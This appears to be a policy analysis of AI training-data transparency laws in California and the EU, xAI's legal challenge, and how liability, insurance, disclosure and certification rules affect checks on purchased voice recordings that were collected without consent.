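| Google | It uses datasets "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law" | Which datasets have a licence and which rely on an exception such as fair use |

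Johnston thinks Anthropic's statement falls short of the law's minimum. For example, Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", when comparable models train on trillions, and doesn't say when it first used them. Johnston also objects that the statement leaves out the print books Anthropic bought and scanned. That objection is weaker, because buying books is arguably a commercial arrangement with a third party. In a separate notice about model training, Anthropic lists "physical texts" among its third-party datasets, along with non-public datasets obtained from businesses. Johnston concedes that Anthropic's California statement may still be the best of its kind.

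Developers can give more detail about free datasets without naming them. QuillBot, which makes writing software, states that it downloaded public datasets from websites that host training data. Without the names, readers can't check whether any of the datasets contain pirated books, as Books3 did.

Other developers will probably copy the large companies' disclosures. Goodwin reports that many had been waiting to see what the large companies would publish. In *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), PYMNTS expects broad descriptions to become the norm.

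### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California in the last days of 2025 over the state's training data disclosure law. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public".

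On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI, finding that the company had not shown it was likely to win. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than political speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a company must show that it is likely to win to stop a law before trial.

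xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law stays in force in the meantime, and Bernal has paused his own proceedings. Even a win for xAI on appeal would bring only temporary relief, because no court has yet decided the constitutional claims.

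The outcome of xAI's lawsuit depends largely on how strictly the judges examine California's law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of the free-speech group's brief, argues for a more relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling would undermine other AI disclosure laws as well.

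A recent climate case may signal legal trouble for rules that require AI developers to report on their suppliers. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reporting of indirect emissions, including those of suppliers. A rule requiring developers to describe how their vendors' contractors recruit speakers would be more like the blocked requirement. However, the court's reasons may not apply to AI developers, because a developer chooses its vendors and copies what they sell.

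### The EU template for purchased data

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, so the policy must cover how the developer finds and respects opt-outs.

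The summary follows a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table shows the sections on data from other parties, with the answers from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Section | What the developer must disclose | What it need not name | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
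| 2.1 Public datasets | Names of the large ones; a general description of the rest | Smaller datasets | Common Crawl, plus a description of others |
| 2.2.1 Data licensed by rights holders or their representatives | Whether it has such licences, and for what kinds of content | The rights holders or their works | "Other", with a note about broad partnerships |
| 2.2.2 Private datasets from other third parties | Whether it has any, and what kinds of content they hold; a list of publicly known ones; a general description of the rest | Datasets that are not publicly known, or who sold them | Yes, for text, image, video and audio; none listed |
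| 2.6 Other sources | A narrative description | The vendors | OpenAI "and our vendors" create data, some of it with experienced professionals |
| 3.1 Opt-outs | Measures to respect them, including, where applicable, those of dataset suppliers | Individual suppliers | Measures for OpenAI's own crawler |

The European Commission justifies its light treatment of licensed data on the grounds that the rights holders signed the agreements and so already know about them. This is convincing for a publisher like News Corp, but less so for people whose work somebody else licensed, such as a narrator whose recordings belong to an audiobook company. It does not apply at all to section 2.2.2, which covers data the developer got from somebody other than the rights holder. The people in those datasets are the least likely to know about the sale, yet a developer can describe all of those datasets in one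 general sentence, as OpenAI did when it wrote that it obtained data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

The ten thousand hours of recorded conversations would probably go into section 2.2.2, since the vendor is an intermediary. If the developer had ordered them directly from a contractor, as ROSS ordered its memos, they might go into section 2.6. The sale of the Spirit Airlines archive is public knowledge, so the template would probably require Google to list the archive by name if it trained a general-purpose model on it. Such cases are rare, and most sellers can avoid this disclosure by keeping their deals private.

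The template also seems to treat scraped data differently depending on who scraped it. A developer that crawls the web, or hires someone to do it, has to summarise the main websites in section 2.3. If a broker scraped the same sites on its own initiative and sold the files, the developer could describe the files generally under section 2.2.2 without naming the websites. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but the recommendation is voluntary and does not mention purchased datasets.

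### The code of practice and datasets bought from others

A developer can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that it complies with the AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The code's drafters changed their minds about whether signatories should check data they buy.

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, would have committed signatories to reasonable copyright due diligence before contracting with a third party for a dataset. In the third draft, from March 2025, the commitment was only to make reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever crawled the material had obeyed robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers what not to access. The final code of July 2025 dropped the measure. Its commitments on collecting data cover crawling by signatories or on their behalf.

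The argument for requiring a check is that without one, a developer can buy content from a vendor that its own crawler would have had to skip. The buyer is also in the best position to demand crawl records, because it can refuse to pay. The argument against is that a developer usually can't verify a vendor's answers about millions of pages, so the duty would produce questionnaires and warranties but little knowledge of how the data was collected. Small developers would also find it harder to get answers than OpenAI or Google. Signatories must comply with copyright law whether or not they have to check.

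The third draft had already kept the duty modest, which the difficulty of verification justifies. It required the buyer only to make an effort to ask one question, and a vendor's refusal to answer would at least have been a warning. A weaker form of the question remains in section 3.1 of the template, where developers describe the opt-outs that their dataset suppliers honoured, "as applicable". OpenAI reported private datasets covering four kinds of content, but described only its own crawler in that section.

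### Enforcement and filings since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to penalise missing or inadequate summaries since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but will not go through the training data work by work. Copyright and privacy law still determine whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

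Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found completed templates for eleven models shortly before that date. They came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Hugging Face and two European projects, Swiss AI and SpeakLeash. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the template. There is no official register, so Maynard searched company websites and model pages and may have missed some. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra came later and is dated 2 September, the day before the model's European release.

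Maynard attributes most of the missing summaries to timing, because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish one. That does not obviously explain the missing summary for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026.

A completed template may also omit required details. Large developers are supposed to list the domain names that make up the top 10% of what they scraped, by amount of content. OpenAI instead gave categories, such as patent repositories and community sites. If the AI Office accepts this, developers will have little reason to be more precise about the data they buy, for which the template requires less detail.

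Enforcement is weaker in California. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably act under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state's Justice Department has asked for funding to do so.

### Three gaps between disclosure and protection

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these fail at three points, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. They discuss training data in general, but all three gaps are at least as wide for data that developers buy.

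The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. If a law aims to let authors protect their copyright, disclosing that a developer uses copyrighted works is not enough, because each author needs to know whether the developer used a particular work. Shen and colleagues say this requires "membership access", a way to check whether a given item is in the training data. No current law provides this access. Shen and colleagues also list vendors' names and contracts among the facts a developer could disclose, but cite no law that requires disclosing either.

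The disclosures would help even less with the buyer's four questions about the recorded conversations. A vendor's name would give a regulator or journalist someone to ask, but would not reveal who the speakers were or what they had agreed to. A speaker with a copy of her call could use membership access to find out that a model had trained on it, and she would know best whether she had agreed, but most speakers have no copy.

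The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues compare AI training data summaries with American food labels, which inspired many of the proposals for such summaries. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling. AI summaries are harder to check than food labels because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but nobody can tell from a finished model whether the developer had a licence for its data.

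Outsiders have more ways to check claims about scraping than claims about purchases. A website's owner can look for OpenAI's crawler in the site's access logs, but only the buyer and seller have records of a purchase, and both may have promised confidentiality. Complaints about purchases would therefore have to come from insiders, such as a contractor's staff. Private lawsuits are unlikely to solve this problem in California, because a plaintiff must have lost money through the failure to disclose and cannot collect civil penalties. Honest disclosure can also lead to a copyright suit that costs the developer much more than the penalty for not disclosing, so a developer may prefer to risk the penalty.

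The impact gap remains even if a summary is complete and accurate, because disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if somebody understands it, has an alternative and acts on it. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame. After the United States required allergen labels for it, more foods listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting was less risky. Developers can similarly protect themselves by stating that their data "may" include copyrighted or personal material. If nearly every model carries that warning, it doesn't help a customer avoid models trained on secretly recorded calls.

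AB 2013 and the EU template do not require a developer to ask its vendors about consent. The US conflict minerals rule at least made companies question their suppliers before reporting that they did not know where their minerals came from. Researchers could look for possible sellers in California's broker register, but neither the broker nor the developer has to name the other.

Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format, one responsible agency with enough staff, and penalties proportional to the violation. They also want the information to be useful to journalists, researchers and other intermediaries, since few consumers will read a dataset summary. The EU has adopted most of the first three recommendations. These changes would make the summaries easier to compare and harder for developers to skip, but the summaries still would not name data vendors.

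### Trade secrets and cost

The developers' best argument is that disclosure would help their competitors. In its reply brief, xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is a realistic worry for purchased data, because a competitor that learned a vendor's name could often order the same files. California's lawyers answer that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. That answer is persuasive for the summaries companies publish now, but would be less so for a law that required a full list of vendors.

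Instead of publishing such a list, a developer could give it to a regulator or an auditor under a duty of confidentiality, much as smelters do with their purchase records. Trade secrecy is therefore a better argument against publishing vendors' names than against recording and checking them.

Developers also resist telling individual rights holders what they used. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, asked lawmakers not to require such disclosure and pointed to the company's growing cooperation with publishers such as the Associated Press. Such cooperation helps organisations large enough to negotiate with OpenAI but does little for individual rights holders such as freelance narrators.

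There is little evidence on the cost of disclosure. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a privacy group's page on a brief it supported, argues that xAI had identified no concrete burden and had already published its summary without apparent harm. This shows that a vague summary imposes little burden, but xAI could reply that a detailed one would impose more. Shen and colleagues also warn against burdening small companies without changing what large ones do.

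The cost of a stricter rule would depend on how far back in the supply chain it reached. Naming direct vendors should be cheap, because the developer already has their contracts and invoices. Finding out which contractors recorded the speech, and what they told the speakers, would cost far more.

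## One purchase of voice data under five sets of rules

A developer that wants to know what a subcontractor told its speakers has to pay someone to ask them. It will usually do this only if it expects to lose more by not asking, and that depends on the law. A hypothetical purchase shows how much the law can matter.

A vendor offers a developer recordings of 4,000 speakers. Ten subcontractors recruited 400 speakers each, and nine of the subcontractors got consent to AI training. The tenth told its speakers that it was testing phone lines, so those 400 never consented. The vendor's spreadsheet lists all 4,000 as having consented. These figures are invented, as are the costs and probabilities below.

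### Calling 22 speakers

The developer picks speakers at random from the full list, phones them and asks what they agreed to. Let f be the share who did not consent, here 10%. One call misses the problem with probability 1 − f, or 90%. Two calls both miss it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and n calls all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad case is therefore:

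1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 22 calls, this comes to about 90%. The size of the purchase hardly matters, so 22 calls would work about as well for 400,000 speakers if a tenth of them had not consented. But if only 1% had not consented, 22 calls would reach at least one of them only about 20% of the time, and the developer would need 230 calls to get to 90%.

The formula assumes that every speaker is equally likely to be sampled, and that everyone sampled replies and answers accurately. If the vendor picks the 22 speakers, it can leave out those from the tenth subcontractor, and the chance of finding a bad case falls to zero. This can happen even if the vendor doesn't know about the deception, for example if it offers speakers from the subcontractor with the tidiest records.

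Missing replies can cause the same problem. If none of the 400 deceived speakers answer and the developer replaces each of them with someone who does, it will find none of them, however many people it calls. If 60% of the consenting speakers reply but only 10% of the deceived ones do, fewer than 2% of the people who reply will have been deceived, and 22 completed calls will have only a 33% chance of finding one. The developer should note which subcontractor recruited the people who didn't answer, and try to reach more of that subcontractor's speakers before it pays.

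If the vendor reveals its subcontractors, the developer could also call three speakers from each. Those 30 calls would be certain to include three deceived speakers, though those speakers would still have to answer. Calling 22 speakers from one randomly chosen subcontractor would be a mistake, because the developer would have only a one-in-ten chance of choosing the subcontractor whose speakers were deceived.

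Some people who consented will have forgotten. If 2% of the people who consented deny it, a developer that rejects a batch after a single denial would reject about 36% of good batches. After a denial, the developer should make more calls and check the consent record before deciding.

### What the check is worth

Economists have a simple way to decide how much checking is enough. According to Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, the economic analysis of accident law began with mostly informal work by legal scholars, notably Guido Calabresi in 1970 and Richard Posner in 1972. John Brown proved some of the basic results in 1973. In the standard model, x is the amount someone spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The best level of care is the one that minimises total expected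 cost:

x + p(x)h

Suppose the check costs $30,000, including tracing and interviewing speakers. It catches 90% of bad batches, which the developer then rejects at no cost, and never flags a good one. Each batch has a 20% chance of being bad, and using a bad batch does $2 million of harm, or $5,000 for each of the 400 speakers.

Without the check, expected harm is 20% of $2 million, or $400,000. The check reduces the chance of accepting a bad batch to 2%, so expected harm falls to $40,000 and the total cost, including $30,000 for the check, is $70,000. Counting everyone's losses, the check is clearly worth doing. It would not be worth doing if only 40 speakers had been deceived and the harm were $200,000, because the check's 22 calls would then prevent only about $8,000 of expected harm.

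But the developer counts only the harm it expects to pay for. Let q be the chance that a harm leads to a paid claim. For voice data, q may be low because speakers seldom find out which models were trained on their recordings.

### Strict liability for the developer

Under strict liability, a developer that does not check expects to pay $400,000 × q in claims. One that checks expects to pay $30,000 for the check and $40,000 × q for the bad batches it misses. Checking reduces expected claims by $360,000 × q, so it saves money overall when q exceeds about 8.3%, or one in twelve.

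The speakers bear any harm that does not lead to a paid claim. If q is 25%, the developer checks, which leaves $40,000 in expected harm. The developer expects to pay $10,000 of that in claims, and the speakers bear the other $30,000. If q is 5%, the developer does not check, and the expected harm is $400,000. The developer expects to pay $20,000 of that in claims, and the speakers bear the other $380,000.

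The 8.3% figure depends on what the developer believes about the vendor. If the developer thinks only 5% of batches are bad, it will not check unless q exceeds 33%. q would also have to be higher, above 13.3%, if replacing a rejected batch cost an extra $100,000.

Courts could make up for missing claims by raising damages. Shavell explains that if an injurer pays for harm h only with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. If q is 5%, damages for this purchase would have to be $40 million. That could be effective against a large developer, but a court would have to estimate how many similar harms never reach court, and such large awards would probably encourage more claims, which would change q.

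### A due-care rule that names the check

Now suppose this check satisfies the legal duty of due care. A developer that calls the 22 speakers spends $30,000 and owes nothing more, even if the calls miss a bad batch. Without the calls, it expects to pay $400,000 × q, so calling costs less when q exceeds 7.5%.

The threshold is lower than under strict liability because checking also frees the developer from liability for bad batches the check misses. The speakers bear all of the remaining $40,000 in expected harm. If q is 8%, they are still better off than under strict liability, because a strictly liable developer would not check, leaving them with $368,000 in uncompensated harm. When q is above 8.3%, the developer checks under either rule, and the speakers do better under strict liability.

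The difference between the thresholds depends on how courts measure harm. Shavell notes that courts could hold a careless party liable only for the harm that due care would have prevented. Under that rule, the developer would save $360,000 × q by checking, and the threshold would again be 8.3%.

A more serious problem is that a developer may do the named check even when it is useless. If the rule lets the vendor pick the 22 speakers, the check may catch nothing, but the developer will still pay for it when q exceeds 7.5% because doing the check removes all its liability. The speakers would then bear the full $400,000. A strictly liable developer has no reason to buy a useless check. A due-care rule therefore has to state who picks the sample and what to do about speakers who don't reply.

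If the rule requires only "reasonable" care, the court has to decide what that means. Under strict liability, it needs to establish only the harm and who caused it. Shavell also points out that people often take too much care when they are unsure how a court will judge them. For example, a developer might call 200 speakers when 22 would be enough.

Due-care rules can also encourage too many purchases. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of drivers who take due care and so ignore the accidents they still cause when deciding how far to drive. Suppose the recordings are worth $50,000 more to the developer than it pays for them, after allowing for batches it rejects. Under the due-care rule, it spends $30,000 on the check and gains $20,000, while the speakers' expected loss is $40,000. If it were strictly liable and every harm led to a paid claim, it would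 not buy the recordings. The Lacey Act reduces this problem for timber by letting the government confiscate illegal wood even from careful importers.

### Strict liability for a vendor with $200,000

One argument for holding the vendor liable comes from Calabresi's early work, in which he looked for the "least-cost avoider", the party that could prevent an accident most cheaply. The vendor has the subcontractors' contracts and can probably get the speakers' phone numbers, so it could do the check for less than the developer.

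But liability may not matter to a small vendor that has too little money to pay damages. Economists call such a party judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the harm as if it cost only $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest.

If the vendor has $200,000 to lose, then without the check it expects to lose 20% × q × $200,000, or $40,000 × q. The check reduces this to $4,000 × q, a saving of $36,000 × q. The check costs $30,000, so it saves the vendor money only when q exceeds about 83%. If q is 25%, the vendor does not check and expects to lose $10,000, while the speakers bear $390,000.

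A due-care rule lowers the vendor's threshold to 75%, which fits Shavell's finding that the problem is less severe under such a rule. Some vendors are too poor for either rule to work. Even if every harm led to a claim, a vendor would not check if it had less than about $167,000 under strict liability, or less than $150,000 under the due-care rule.

These thresholds assume that the $30,000 for the check is separate from the vendor's $200,000. If the vendor pays for the check out of the same money, it has only $170,000 left to lose, and the strict-liability threshold falls slightly, to 82%. Shavell notes that care costs less for a party that might otherwise lose the money in court.

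Economists have often treated escaping a claim and being unable to pay it as the same problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them. Higher damages can make up for claims that a party escapes but not for assets it lacks, so the vendor will treat a possible $40 million award exactly like a $2 million one.

The problem is likely to be common among vendors that collect data through an app. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal-service companies that can serve thousands of users cheaply but could not pay for even a fraction of the harm from a systematic error. A small recording contractor can also reach thousands of people with few assets.

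### Making someone with money responsible

One solution is to hold a richer party liable as well. Shavell gives the example of a large contractor that has a reason to supervise its small subcontractor because it is liable for accidents the subcontractor causes. Here the richer party would be the developer. An indemnity from the vendor would reduce the developer's incentive to check only slightly, because the vendor could cover only $200,000 of the $2 million. The developer's threshold under strict liability would rise from 8.3% to 9.3%.

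If a court divides fault between the two companies, the speakers' compensation can depend on the percentages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a rule under which a defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay the whole sum if the other has no money. A defendant with 50% or less pays only its own share. If the developer is 60% at fault, the speakers can collect the full $2 million from it. If the developer is 40% at fault, they get $800,000 from it and at most $200,000 from the vendor, so at least half of their loss remains unpaid.

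Lawmakers could instead require the vendor to buy $2 million of liability insurance. The vendor would not buy it voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses the vendor could never pay anyway. Suppose q is 25% and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium would be $100,000 for a vendor that does not check and $10,000 for one that does. The $90,000 saving would easily justify the $30,000 check.

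This works only if the insurer can tell whether the vendor checked. If it can't, the vendor pays the same premium either way and has no reason to check, although the insurance would still pay the speakers who claim. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can then make a party less careful, since without insurance it would risk its own assets.

Lawmakers could also ban vendors with less than $2 million in assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can exclude parties that should take part. A $2 million minimum would exclude a small contractor that treats its speakers well, even if it could easily pay for the modest harm it is likely to cause.

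Good evidence supports compulsory insurance in the oil industry. In 2001 Texas required drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental performance improved substantially and that most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations did not change. The small firms with the worst records left the market. Insurers could base premiums on a driller's safety record, which they might not be able to do with data vendors.

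Risk can also move to companies with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that US oil and gas wells with low revenue were especially likely to pass to lower-revenue firms. Wells that changed hands produced similar amounts afterwards, but their owners were less likely to seal them. Sealing typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. If only vendors were liable for missing consent, risky recordings might similarly end up with the poorest vendors.

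Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is cautious about requiring insurance for ordinary AI risks, despite working for an AI insurance company. Trout thinks a requirement would do the most good for rare disasters that cost more than $100 million and harm people who are not the developer's customers. The speakers are not the developer's customers, but $2 million is far below that threshold. Trout's preferred requirement would apply to a few major developers, so it would not cover this vendor.

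### Mandatory disclosure

The law could instead require the developer to publish what it knows about the speakers' consent, without making anyone liable if consent is missing. A developer that has not checked can truthfully publish that it does not know. It will check only if its customers reward it when a batch passes. Since 82% of batches would pass, including the 2% that are bad but undetected, each pass would have to bring in at least $36,600 to cover the cost of checking.

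A duty to disclose can even discourage checking. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that companies investigate more when they can keep bad results secret. Suppose the developer has already trained on the recordings, so it is too late to reject them. A good result would earn it $100,000 in extra sales, and publishing a bad one would cost it $500,000. If it may keep a bad result secret, checking has an expected gain of $52,000. If it must publish, the 18% chance of a bad result makes that an expected loss of $38,000, so it doesn't check and nobody learns about the tenth subcontractor.

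Voluntary disclosure is not always better than mandatory disclosure, because customers seldom hear bad news when companies can choose what to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better overall when companies are not liable or are liable only if they fail to take due care. Under strict liability, they find no difference, because customers who will be fully compensated do not need to know the risk. That reasoning does not apply well to this purchase, because the people at risk are the speakers, who may need the disclosure to discover that they have a claim. If publishing the subcontractors' names raised q from 5% to 10%, a strictly liable developer would start to check.

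Lawmakers could also require the vendor to tell the developer what it knows. But a vendor that already suspects the tenth subcontractor may then avoid asking questions whose answers it would have to pass on. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result when sellers start out knowing more than buyers. A duty to make the 22 calls and disclose the result would avoid this problem, but someone would have to enforce it.

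### A certificate paid for by the vendor

Finally, suppose that developers pay $50,000 more for certified recordings and reject any batch that fails certification. The vendor chooses a certifier and pays it $30,000 to check the batch. If the certifier is careful and passes only 10% of bad batches, a vendor that knows its batch is bad won't apply, because the expected premium of $5,000 is less than the fee. If the certifier is lenient and passes 80% of bad batches, the same vendor will apply, because the expected premium is $40,000. Dishonest vendors start to apply once a certifier passes more than 60% of bad batches.

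If every vendor applies for certification, a careful certifier reduces the share of bad batches from 20% overall to 2.4% among those it passes. A lenient one reduces it only to 16.7%, but its certificate may look the same to the developer. Vendors have reason to choose the lenient certifier, and auditors in the Gujarat trial reported more honestly when factories no longer chose or paid them. With the lenient certifier, expected harm is $320,000, and certification provides no compensation for it. If courts also accepted any certificate as due care, the developer would have little reason to check whether the certifier was careful.

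### The five rules compared

The table shows how much expected harm the speakers would bear without compensation. It assumes that customers ignore the disclosures, that the certifier is lenient, and that there is no liability under the last two rules.

| Rule | If q is 5% | If q is 25% | If q is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the developer | $380,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Due-care rule for the developer | $380,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
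| Strict liability for a vendor with $200,000 | $398,000 | $390,000 | $36,000 |
| Mandatory disclosure | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Certificate paid for by the vendor | $320,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |

When q is 5%, the lenient certificate does best, even though it misses four out of five bad batches, because none of the liability rules gets anyone to check. When q is 25%, making the developer liable works far better than any of the other rules. The choice between strict liability and due care matters much less than whether the liable company has money and whether speakers can bring claims.

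In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) says the choice between regulation and liability depends partly on whether parties could pay for the harm they cause and whether they might escape being sued. Both factors favour regulation here. But a regulator that required the 22 calls would also need to inspect often enough, or impose large enough fines, to make skipping them unprofitable. If it inspected 3% of purchases, the fine for skipping a $30,000 check would have to exceed $1 million, which a large developer could pay but the vendor could not.
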